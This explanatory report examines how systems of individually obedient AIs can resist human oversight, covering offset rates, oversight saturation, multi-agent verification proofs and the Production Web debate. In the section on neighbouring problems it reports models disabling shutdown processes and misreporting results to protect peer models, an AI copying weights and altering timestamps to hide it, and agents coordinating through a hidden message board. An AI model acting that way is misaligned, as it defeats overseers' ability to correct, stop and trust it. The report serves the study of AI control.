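# System-level resistance to oversight when every AI complies

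## What does it mean for a system to resist when its parts obey?

System-level resistance to oversight is a hypothesised way of losing control of AI, in which people cannot stop or correct a market, supply chain or institution in time, or without unacceptable losses, even though every AI working inside it obeys orders. The problem comes from how the parts of the system adjust to one another and how much else has come to rely on them. Most research on loss of control instead concerns an AI that refuses an order or deceives the people who give it.

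*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a small case from a public experiment in which several AI agents shared a file system. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as buying, pricing or approving, with little step-by-step human direction. One agent asked another to use a contact list that had never existed. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The others took the file as evidence that a real list had recently been corrupted, and the whole group began trying to recover it. The agents kept searching even though people repeatedly told them that there had never been a list.

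### Terms and a test

Oversight is the ability of people with legitimate authority to see what a system does, correct it and stop it. An intervention is a specific act of oversight, such as an order to halt, change or withdraw something. A component is any single AI, firm, office or person in the system, and it complies when it carries out the orders and rules addressed to it. A component that has received no order can therefore expand, reprice or find a new supplier while remaining fully compliant.

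A system resists oversight when someone with the authority orders an end to some outcome, every AI carries out the orders addressed to it, and the outcome still persists, returns, or ends only at a prohibitive cost. This definition needs a deadline and a judgment of what ending the outcome is worth, both set in advance. Otherwise, almost any slow or expensive reform would count as resistance.

The agents searching for their contact list only partly meet the test. People corrected them on a fact, but the department doesn't report that anyone ordered them to stop searching, and they might well have stopped if told to.

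An order that is too narrow would also meet the test as it stands. If an official tells three sellers to withdraw a product and forgets the other forty, the product stays on sale although no AI has disobeyed, and the remedy is a better order. So the label is informative only when the authority has used the widest order it can lawfully give and enforce. How wide that is depends on who owns the components. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind the government summary, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may run every agent and can then intervene on all of them. Several organisations may bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and then none of them can intervene on all the agents. Or the agents may meet on public infrastructure that has no central authority.

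In the strict form of system-level resistance, every component complies, including people and firms. In the weak form, every AI complies, but people or firms that depend on the AIs obstruct the intervention. For example, a manager appeals, a ministry delays, or a company shifts the work to a subsidiary. The weak form is much easier to believe, since people obstructed regulators long before AI existed. Evidence for it does not support the strict form, which is a stranger claim, close to what the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps.

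The more familiar definition of loss of control only partly overlaps with this one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. System-level resistance involves the same difficulty in regaining control, but each AI can stay firmly under its owner's control while nobody controls the system they form.

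### How much of an order comes undone

Persistence comes in degrees, so it helps to measure it. This report introduces its own measure, the offset rate, which is the share of an intervention's expected effect that other components undo by adjusting.

Suppose ten firms each make 10 units of something harmful, and three of them obey an order to stop. Output should fall from 100 to 70. But the other seven, which received no order, make 24 more units between them to supply the customers left behind, so output falls only to 94. The offset rate, the share of the removed output that other firms replace, is 24/30, or 0.8.

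At an offset rate of 0 the order has its full effect, and at 1 it has none. The rate can exceed 1 if the remaining firms add more output than the order removed, and it is negative if the order scares them into cutting back too. An order to all ten firms would bring output to zero, at least until a new firm opened. The offset rate is therefore specific to one intervention in one system at one date.

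The offset rate also depends on a guess about what would have happened without the order. If demand was already rising and the seven firms would have added 10 units that month anyway, then only 14 of their 24 extra units are a reaction to the order, and the offset rate drops to 14/30, a little under 0.5. A higher estimate of background growth makes the market look more governable, so people will argue for a high or low figure depending on which conclusion they want.

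The offset rate also doesn't measure the harm a halt causes. If the ten firms made a medicine with a dangerous side effect, and a halt removed every unit but left patients untreated, the offset rate would be 0, but the system could still count as resistant. This condition is called dependence, which means that stopping the system would damage other things people value.

### Losing control without disobedience

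In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that writers on the subject rarely define control before discussing its loss. They propose that people are in control when they can choose realistic goals that would not come about by themselves, and then reliably reach them. This definition focuses on what people can still get done rather than on what an AI does, and it makes control relative to who holds it and at what level. In the ten-firm example, each of the seven expanding firms is in control of its own output, but the regulator is not in control of the total.

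On this account, control has four requirements, and each can fail while every AI does as it is told. Someone must be able to set and change goals. There must be a working control loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. There must be enough capacity and enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbances the environment produces, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, the goals of any subsystems must fit well enough with the goals of the whole.

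Goal-setting fails when a deadlocked government cannot pass a law. No AI is involved in that failure, and every AI may be waiting to follow instructions. This is a real loss of control, but it falls outside the test above because nobody has given an order for the system to resist.

The control loop is more relevant. Its sensing can lag, as when a party plans a campaign using polls from before a scandal. The right kind of intervention can also come at the wrong time or place. Chin and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who correctly prescribes antibiotics that arrive too late, and of the Maginot Line, a sophisticated French defence that the German army bypassed through Belgium. The order to the three firms is like the Maginot Line in that it works perfectly where it applies but can be bypassed.

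Variety can run short when too many demands arrive at once, a problem that matters especially for software. A company that can answer one freedom-of-information request may fail when a thousand arrive together, even if each is easy. An overseer could fail in the same way if adjustments needing correction arrived faster than anyone could examine them, even though each AI would obey a correction immediately. Reid and colleagues expect something similar when agents work at machine speed but escalation procedures assume a human pace. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A regulator may have the legal power to halt a whole market but never use it because of the damage a halt would cause, so in practice it lacks that power.

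Conflicting goals sometimes lead to disobedience, as when a delivery driver steals the load. But goals can also conflict between parts that each follow their own instructions faithfully. One manager cuts costs by dismissing staff while another raises output by hiring them. Two booksellers on Amazon each used a repricing program, and when both programs priced the same book, they drove its price past $23 million, which nobody could sensibly pay.

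The framework is so broad that it covers broken thermostats and missed flights, and most of its examples are everyday cases chosen to make a mechanism clear. They show that control can fail without disobedience, but not how often or how badly groups of AIs would fail in this way.

### Three neighbouring problems

An AI that resists its own shutdown, or another AI's, is a different problem. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that all eight leading models tested disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model, for instance by disabling a shutdown process or misreporting results. In *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, Toback describes a simulated task in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to wipe a server that held another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Toback reports that Gemini copied the weights elsewhere and altered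 timestamps to hide the copying.

AIs can also conspire. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recounts how OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and coordinated through a hidden message board made of filenames. OpenAI unknowingly cleared the board, and the agents later set it up again. The board's return resembles system-level resistance, but the agents were doing something nobody had authorised, so this is not a case in which every AI complies. Pricing programs that arrive at high prices without exchanging messages can be such a case, since they may not be hiding anything or breaking any rule.

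The Amazon book case is an ordinary accident that falls just outside the definition of resistance. Two obedient programs produced an absurd price that neither seller wanted, but either seller could have stopped the climb by typing in a new one. A far more harmful accident would also fall outside the definition if one instruction were enough to end it, no matter how much damage it did before anyone gave that instruction.

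### Why tests of one AI at a time would miss it

Safety research mostly examines AI systems one at a time. For example, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses observable behaviours to assess how far a given frontier AI system satisfies the conditions for loss of control. Such work assumes that a perfectly aligned system, one that robustly pursues what its developers intend, will remain controllable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. It seems right for one AI and its developer, but it does not settle what happens when there are ten AIs and ten owners.

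If a laboratory tested the ten firms' AIs one at a time, all ten would pass. When the laboratory orders an AI to stop production, production falls from 10 to 0, and the offset rate is 0 because no other firms are present to fill the gap. In the market, the same AIs are just as obedient, but the offset rate is 0.8. Testing each AI more carefully would not remove this discrepancy, because the reaction that undoes the order comes from components that the test leaves out.

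In a similar formal result, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input when alone but form an unsafe system together. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) model deference to humans more directly in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, where an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. They call an agent individually corrigible if, when every other agent is off, it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. This is roughly what a test of one AI measures.

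Their worked example has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes chooses badly. Each agent expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose it. If both campaigns run, they share one budget. When the second agent is off, waiting for the manager is worth 0.49 to the first agent and launching at once is worth 0.48, so it waits. If the second agent is going to launch, launching is worth −0.10 to the first agent and waiting is worth −0.18, because the manager might choose to run only the second campaign. So the first agent launches too. The second agent reasons the same way, and the only stable pair of pure strategies, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, is for both to launch without asking.

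This is a borderline case of system-level resistance. Launching at once means overriding the manager's off-switch, so the agents stop complying, and the example fits neither the strict nor the weak form. The model is also small. Its agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and never revise their beliefs, and the margin in favour of waiting was already thin. Still, it shows that two agents can each pass the individual test and fail together. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the failure disappears when the value of both actions is exactly the sum of their separate values, but they regard this condition as fragile because even slight departures from it can break the result.

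The obvious remedy is to test the whole system, but formally a system of agents is just a bigger agent, so the results in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* about the difficulty of verifying one agent apply to it too. In practice hardly anyone tests whole systems, and Anderson found almost no tests of groups in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. One reason may be that there is not yet much to test. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few were deliberately connecting their agents to one another. Where agents from different companies do meet, a realistic stop test would need all the owners to take part, including those whose agents are expected to carry on.

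## How can obedient parts make a system that is hard to stop?

When one AI in a market obeys an order to stop, the firms, customers and other AIs around it react. Their reactions can undo the order or make it too damaging to give. Six mechanisms can cause this without any AI disobeying. They often occur together, but they need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Replacement

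In the ten-firm example, the order removed three suppliers but left the demand, so the others expanded. AIs will do the same if their standing instructions are to serve anyone who pays enough.

Suppose three AI agents bid for advertising space on a website that sells fake medicines. They offer $1.00, $0.95 and $0.90 per thousand views, and the website takes the highest bid. A regulator orders the top bidder to stop. It complies, and the website sells the space to the next bidder for $0.95. Without other bidders, the website would have lost the full $1.00. It lost only $0.05, so the offset rate is 0.95. If the other two bids had been $0.20 or less, the rate would have been at most 0.2. Replacement offsets more of an order's effect when close substitutes have spare capacity.

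Here the regulator could order all three bidders to stop. New bidders replacing them could defeat an order that broad only if they appeared faster than the regulator could reach them or operated where it had no power.

### Dependence

People build on a system because it is useful, then let the alternatives lapse because they no longer need them. Each step is sensible, but it makes the system more disruptive to stop.

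Suppose a hospital group lets an AI agent order its blood supplies. In the first year, the staff who used to place the orders still work there, and each week without the agent would cost $20,000 in overtime. By the fifth year, those staff have left, the suppliers accept only automated orders, and each week without the agent would cost $2 million in postponed operations. If a fault in the agent wastes $100,000 a week in both years, switching it off makes sense in the first but not in the fifth, at least until the hospitals rebuild their ability to order without it. In both years, the agent would stop at once if told to.

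Keeping a human reviewer doesn't necessarily prevent this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation wears down the skills that oversight requires. Automation leaves people least prepared for rare events, which demand the most from an overseer.

### Speed

Agents can act faster than people can check them, and the number of actions to check grows with the number of agents. Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to judge a proposed action and can therefore judge 160 in an eight-hour day. Four agents that each send 40 proposals fill the day. Twenty agents send 800, which leaves 36 seconds per proposal. The reviewer starts to trust the agents' proposals, then to approve them by reflex, and the organisation may not notice until something goes wrong.

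Five reviewers would restore the three minutes, so at this scale the problem is mainly cost. When agents act within milliseconds, hiring more reviewers can't help. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), if the window for a decision is shorter than a competent reviewer needs, the action should run within limits fixed in advance instead of waiting in an approval queue. Circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically, are an example of such limits.

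Speed produces resistance when the process keeps changing before each correction arrives. For instance, an order might ban one set of prices after the agents have lawfully moved on to another. If a late order still ends the process, speed has caused only an accident.

### Divided authority

A process can span so many owners or countries that no single order can stop all of it. Each authority controls its own part, but the harm may come from the combined effect of all the parts, which no one authority controls.

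*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) shows how a group of agents can break a shared limit even when each agent passes its own check. If two agents share a budget of 10 and each checks only its own spending, each can validly spend 6, for a total of 12. Heng also tested a team of three AI agents with a joint limit of 20 commands. The team broke the limit in all five runs, and in four out of five when the agents could see a running total. It never broke the limit when the software running the agents kept the count and blocked the twenty-first command. Five runs is a small sample, but it suggests that showing agents the total is a poor substitute for enforcing the limit.

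One company can install such software for all its agents, but two countries may have no equivalent. If each country lets its factories put a total of 6 tonnes of a pollutant a year into a lake that can absorb 10, then 12 tonnes can go in even though every factory obeys the law.

Divided authority also divides information. Heng proves that if n situations look identical to a decision-maker and each needs a different action, no strategy can guarantee a better than 1/n chance of choosing the right one. If a regulator's dashboard gives the same reading for ten faults, each with its own remedy, the regulator can't guarantee a better than one in ten chance of picking the right remedy. To improve on that, it needs another source of data, not more time to deliberate.

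### Correlated failure

Several components can fail together because they share a model, data or a supplier. If three payment companies each go down on 1% of days for unrelated reasons, all three will be down on about one day in a million. If every outage comes from a fault in a model they share, all three will be down on one day in a hundred.

A regulator that halts a faulty AI usually counts on another to take over. If the substitutes have the same fault, halting one AI moves its customers to another with that fault, and halting all of them leaves the customers with no AI to use. A monitor that runs on the same model as the AI it checks may also miss exactly the errors that the model makes. Experiments have found that different AI agents often make the same errors.

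Agents can also come to share an error by copying one another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that a small number of hostile agents can push a population into a harmful consensus that persists after the manipulation ends. This case falls outside the strict form because some of the agents are hostile. But the consensus persists because ordinary agents follow the majority, so removing the hostile agents after it has formed would not end it.

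### Selection

Competition can remove human checks from a market even if no firm abandons its own. Suppose half of a market belongs to firms that have a person approve each large order, and these firms grow by 5% a year. The other half approve orders automatically and grow by 15%. After ten years the careful firms have about 29% of the market, and after twenty about 14%. A regulator whose emergency plan relies on those human approvers can then reach only about a seventh of the market through them. Andrew Critch's Production Web, a story about an economy of automated companies, depends heavily on this kind of pressure.

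Firms can also keep a human approver who lacks the time, evidence or authority to challenge the machine. Under organisational pressure, the approver's review turns into confirmation of the machine's output. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this fictional human oversight.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models selection with an imaginary farming economy. AI agents grow barley or hops, trade with each other to make beer, and divide the beer between people and expansion. When a farm dies, the surviving farms' chances of taking it over are proportional to how much they have invested in expanding. An agent that gives people half its beer therefore expands half as fast as one that gives them nothing. If there are equal numbers of both and they all trade, the selfish agents take two of every three vacant farms.

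Chassang also ran the game with agents steered by a language model that followed written principles. Agents that simply shared soon disappeared. Agents that refused to trade with selfish ones lasted longer but also collapsed. The most durable agents shared, and shut others out, only while they formed a large enough majority. Design can therefore slow selection pressure, though here that meant being less generous when outnumbered. The simulated agents are poor models of obedient AIs, because they rewrite their own principles between rounds and no human controls them. But the arithmetic of expansion would work the same way on firms whose AIs never changed.

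### Which of these need an AI that resists?

Oliver Sourbut's *Can’t we just unplug it?* grew out of a visit to the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, where officials asked whether people could just unplug a dangerous AI. Sourbut lists six properties that make any system, from a bank to a pandemic, hard to unplug. Enough of even one property can make a system very hard to stop.

| Sourbut's property | Meaning | Closest mechanism above | Needs something that resists? |
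|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | It gains power too fast for anyone to react | Speed | No |
| Imperceptibility | Nobody notices its power or its harm in time | Speed, divided authority | No, though a deceptive AI would be harder to see |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure | Replacement | No |
| Dependence | Stopping it would damage other valuable things | Dependence | No |
| Defence | It acts against attempts to stop it | None | Yes |
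| Expansionism | It copies itself, spreads or grows | Replacement, selection | No, since people copy software and companies grow |

Only defence requires an opponent by definition. The opponent need not be an AI, because Sourbut's examples of systems with defences include large companies and governments. Defence by people or firms counts as the weak form of system-level resistance, while the strict form excludes defence altogether.

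Sourbut instead groups the properties by who has a reason to create them. Developers have commercial reasons to build in rapidity, robustness and dependence, while a system would have its own reasons to develop imperceptibility, defence and expansionism. This grouping is about incentives, so a harm could still go unnoticed, or a program could still spread, without any AI wanting it to. Sourbut expected the earliest trouble to come from dependence, including people's emotional attachment to AI systems.

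Nothing on the list closely matches correlated failure, and divided authority comes up only in the question of who the "we" who want to unplug something would be.

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow offered an older explanation of why some systems are hard to interrupt. He called a system tightly coupled when each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few substitutes. A bakery whose dough must reach the oven within minutes is tightly coupled, unlike a warehouse with a month's stock. Perrow thought accidents were hardest to avoid in tightly coupled systems whose parts also affect one another in ways nobody planned, which he called interactive complexity.

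Tight coupling worsens the problems of speed and dependence. Adding slack, such as spare capacity and alternative suppliers, should reduce both, but it also makes replacement easier. The spare capacity that would keep patients supplied during a halt also lets other firms take over the activity the regulator has halted. An overseer would want plenty of slack in the supply of what people need and none in the harmful activity, but the same market often supplies both.

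In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist Rushby considers loosening a system in another way, by giving its components more autonomy so they can adapt when something goes wrong. Rushby warns that this may make the whole system harder to design, because intelligent components can frustrate the system's goals.

### A lending market in which every check passes

All six mechanisms raise the question of how much we can infer about a whole system when every component passes its own check. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the AI lab of the bank Santander, uses a simple model of lending to show that we can sometimes infer very little.

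In the model, lenders lower an applicant's score when they are less certain of it. People with short credit histories are harder to assess, so they lose more points. For example, suppose there are two groups, one with long credit histories and one with short ones, and true creditworthiness is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both. Every lender subtracts 5 points from long-history applicants and 15 from short-history applicants, then approves anyone who still has at least 60.

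An applicant with a long history needs a true creditworthiness of 65 to get a loan, and 35% of that group qualify. An applicant with a short history needs 75, and only 25% qualify. The approval rates differ by 10 percentage points even though the groups are equally creditworthy. Applicants between 65 and 75 get a loan only if they have a long history.

Each lender checks whether two applicants with the same reduced score get the same decision, and they always do. If a regulator that allows a gap of at most 5 points finds a gap of 10 and orders every lender to follow its own check, no decisions change, because the lenders are already following it. Stricter lending doesn't help either. If every lender raises the cutoff to 70, approvals fall to 25% and 15%, and the gap is still 10, because it comes from the difference between the two deductions.

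A regulator could equalize approval rates by ordering every lender to subtract 10 points from everyone, which would give both groups a rate of 30%. So the market resists a regulator that can only enforce each lender's check, but not one that knows the cause and can change it.

The gap can also widen without any lender failing its check. If all the lenders react to the same bad news about losses by doubling their deductions, to 10 and 30 points, approvals fall to 30% and 10%. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated a similar process with 200 lending components. Over 400 steps the gap grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, while the local checks recorded no violations. When a monitor tracked the gap itself and restricted some components whenever it grew too large, the gap stayed at about 5 points. These figures are weak evidence about real banks, because the researchers programmed the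 components to become more cautious over time, which built in much of the widening, and gave the monitor a perfect view of the gap.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Several proofs show more generally that individually safe agents can be unsafe in combination. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives perhaps the smallest case. Two agents have different capabilities, and a forbidden outcome requires both, so the agents can reach it only together. Spera shows that this kind of failure can occur only if some step has at least two simultaneous requirements. If every capability depended on only one other, any combination of safe agents would also be safe.

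*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* describes pairs of agents that are each safe alone but unsafe together. They work like keys and locks. A key agent sends a number, and a lock agent runs a dangerous program only if it receives the number that matches it. Each is safe on its own because a key runs nothing and a lock receives nothing. If there are two keys and two matching locks, key 1 is safe with lock 2 and key 2 is safe with lock 1, so a list of approved agents that allows every safe pair must include all four. But that list also allows key 1 with lock 1, which is unsafe. Therefore, no list of individually approved agents can allow every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one.

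An analyst can instead examine the whole system as one larger agent. A separate proof in the same paper shows that this always gives an answer in principle for agents with finite memory, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with a thousand possible states each have 10<sup>30</sup> joint states. The analyst also needs to see inside every agent, and is unlikely to have that access when the agents belong to competitors.

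Checking agents in pairs takes less work, but Heng shows that it can fail too. Suppose teams A and B must use the same version of a file format, B and C must use the same version, and A and C must use different versions. Any two of these requirements can hold together, but not all three. A reviewer who checks only whether each pair of teams could agree would approve every pair. Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any fixed group size, some contradictions appear only in a larger group.

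A theorem from database theory, which Heng credits to Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis, shows that pairwise checks are enough when the overlaps between agents form a tree, with no loops. Examples are a chain and a team in which everyone reconciles with one central hub. The three-team contradiction stays hidden only while the teams compare what they could accept. Once each team commits to a version, comparing the versions exposes it. An organisation can arrange its agents around a hub if it runs all of them, but this is usually not possible for firms that meet in an open market.

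### What the proofs leave open

These results establish that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but not how often this happens. The examples are deliberately small and artificial, and most developers would not call a lock agent safe when it carries a dangerous program and is waiting for a signal to run it. Spera notes that logicians have long known the underlying mathematical pattern, and that security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions combine into harmful ones.

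Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks, taken from public tests of AI systems that use several tools, contained a step that needed two or more things at once. This suggests that the precondition for the failure is common. But the figure is not an estimate of danger, because most such steps are harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary.

Experiments with real agents could supply the missing frequencies. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites several studies to argue that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but it concedes that the studies use "alignment" in different senses and that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

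Most of the proofs are also about reaching a bad outcome, whereas resistance is about failing to end one. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) come closer to resistance in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*. They analyse by hand a small model in which no single agent could defeat a lawful stop, but some combinations of agents could.

Rushby explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines because a third component can disrupt two others that work correctly together. But an aeroplane has a fixed design and a manufacturer responsible for all of it. A market gains and loses components every day, so a certificate for the whole market could be out of date before testing was finished.

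## Could control be lost if every AI served its owner?

In the proofs about locks, keys and shared limits, the agents do nothing to avert the failure they jointly cause. A more capable AI that truly served its owner might foresee the failure, warn the owner and help arrange a way to avoid it. Since 2021, AI researchers have argued about whether that would be enough.

Most of the argument is about aligned AIs, and alignment is a higher standard than compliance. An aligned AI carries out its owner's orders and also tries to do what its owner wants whenever no order applies.

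### The walkers and the restaurant

Critch set out the pessimistic case in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), using the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people in front choose the path, but they can swap places with those behind without changing where the group eats. Critch calls such a process robust because it recovers when someone disturbs one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who performs which step.

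Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than keeping one walker away from the restaurant. Critch suspects that some dangerous processes involving AI are similar. Aligning or shutting down one company's system would not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete. An order to one participant might have an offset rate near 1, while a change that reached everyone might have a rate near 0.

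A robust process needs something to keep it on course, and Critch suggests that in an economy this is competitive pressure, which acts as a control loop. Just as a thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room cools, competition shrinks slow producers and enlarges fast ones, whichever firms they are. Critch advises against thinking of the loop as an agent, and adds that some robust processes are good for people.

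### The Production Web

Critch's main illustration is a story in which several technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that adopt it make decisions faster, and firms that don't fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Their robotic factories can build almost anything, so they soon need no supplies from outside their own network, called the production web. They replace their human workers, giving them generous severance packages, and switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow.

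Regulators can no longer trace where the money goes. They also struggle to bring a case, because American competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of very cheap goods. The companies' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, the factories are too widespread, well defended and necessary to stop. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

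In a second version the software replaces engineers before managers, and the ending is the same. Version 1c, in which the banks automate and keep up, is the closest to system-level resistance. Governments now have records to inspect, and they demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. But some countries attract the companies with looser rules, and their economies boom. Stricter countries loosen their own rules or lose influence. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive, so they never attempt it.

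Even version 1c is not the strict form of system-level resistance, because the companies and their dependants would fight. It is closer to the weak form, though the story doesn't establish that the AIs would obey a shutdown order. In the sentence that drew most of the criticism, Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned in the software's early days to produce profitable business practices.

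### What would an aligned chief executive do?

In the comments under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked at what point an aligned firm would act against its shareholders. Such a firm would also automate fully, trade within the web and produce as efficiently as it could. It would then give the proceeds to its owners to spend on whatever they valued. Competition explains why firms invest heavily, but not why the eventual returns would stop reaching people. Another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, also read the story as one about AIs that were not aligned with their users in the first place.

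Christiano also asked why the AI chief executive would stay silent. If it could see a catastrophe coming, an aligned executive would explain the danger to the board. He also did not see why the machines would let people run out of food. In the story, they can still secure electricity and build factories, so aligned machines could put the same effort into farmland and water.

Christiano's last objection was about cost. Suppose people on average reinvest 99% of their income and one cautious person reinvests 95%, spending the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the fall is even smaller, about 31%. Taxes and wars redistribute wealth far faster. People could therefore spend some of their income on human values for a very long time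 without being outcompeted.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that it isn't safe to treat numbers very close to 1 as 1. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that nobody corrects the errors as they compound, and that assumption is in dispute.

Critch's more specific reply described how a board might lose touch with its AI. At first the board meets regularly with the AI executive and corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree on a limit. Critch noted that competition law discourages such agreements. On this account, the failure lies in bargaining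 between companies, since the AI warned its board.

Christiano did not accept that this AI was aligned. To Christiano, an assistant that keeps its owner happy day to day while drifting from what the owner really wants is a central example of misalignment. An assistant that returns its owner's property only when the owner checks every day has also failed.

This part of the dispute is partly about what "aligned" means, but the definition affects which tests people would run. Critch's executive would pass a test of compliance because it follows every instruction, including the instruction to stop asking, but it would fail Christiano's test. So Christiano could be right that well-aligned AIs would prevent the Production Web, even if merely obedient ones might still build it.

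Critch also described a mechanism that works between countries. Two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a subculture that cares only about efficient production develops within one of them. The subculture's firms give its parent culture an advantage, and the rival culture copies them to keep up. The production-minded parts of both cultures then cooperate with each other better than the wider cultures do, and eventually overwhelm those cultures.

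Christiano tested this on two imaginary widget industries, one American and one Chinese. An American firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose money to firms that sold theirs, so competition would select against sharing. Critch answered that two firms might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why the firms would find such deals easier to make than their governments would, and the larger story depends on that difference.

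The alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested that the story is plausible only if alignment and coordination both fail. Critch agreed, but the two still disagreed about which failure further research would do more to prevent.

### Could the AIs negotiate a way out?

Kosoy argued that solving alignment might also solve coordination. If each AI serves its owner, the owners can ask their AIs to design better ways to cooperate. AIs that do not yet cooperate would also have a reason to change themselves so that they do, even if they saw only a small chance that others would do the same. Kosoy called this plausible but not established.

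A simple game shows why a small chance could be enough. Suppose two firms can each race or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A firm's AI could adopt a rule of holding back if the other AI has the same rule and racing otherwise. If the other AI has adopted it too, the firm gets 3 instead of 1. If the other AI races regardless, the firm gets 1, the same as it would have without the rule. Any chance that the rival has adopted the rule therefore makes it worth adopting.

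This works only if each AI can read the other's rule reliably and without reducing its payoff. Suppose checking reduces the payoff by 0.1. The possible gain is 2, so the chance that the other AI has adopted the rule must now exceed 5% for checking to be worthwhile, which is still a low threshold. Cooperation is harder in a larger group. If ten firms must all hold back for the deal to work, and each of the other nine independently joins with probability one half, they all join about once in 500 tries. The expected gain is then about 0.004, far less than the 0.1 lost by checking. Even if each joins with a probability of 90%, all nine do so only 39% of the time.

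The owners also have to permit the deal. If a company's board has told its AI to move fast and ignore rivals, the AI can't commit the company to slowing down without exceeding its authority. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, similarly argued in 2025 that if half of the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty against reckless competition and the other half think the idea is stupid, the competition continues. He doubted that an AI that faithfully follows people's preferences would supply wisdom that the people lack.

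Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, thought only a few parties would be essential. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion, and AI was even more concentrated. Governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much lesser reasons, so they would surely act if honest AI advisers told them they were about to die. They could also give up some growth and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman made an exception for a world where AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

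Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control step by step this century until humanity died out against its will. Shulman thought that the great powers might knowingly take enormous risks, but that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the danger. These forecasts were personal judgments.

Shulman's argument is strongest for extinction, which every government has an interest in avoiding. It is weaker for harms that one country can shift onto others or that fall on people with little influence. In those cases, a government with an honest AI adviser might understand the harm and still allow it for the income.

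### Gradual disempowerment

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (first released in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. They start by explaining why these systems serve people as well as they do. People have some direct control through voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, because companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on.

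Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If half the workforce stopped working for a year, the government would lose $40 billion, so it has a strong reason to listen to workers. Later, AI does most of the work and wage taxes bring in only $10 billion. The same strike would now cost the government $5 billion. AI companies supply the other $90 billion, so halting them would cost it far more. Workers still have the right to strike and vote, and every AI still obeys its owner.

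Culture could lose a similar constraint. In the past, a society whose ideas stopped people from working or surviving tended to lose out to other societies. Once production no longer depends on people, ideas that harm them can spread without making the society poorer.

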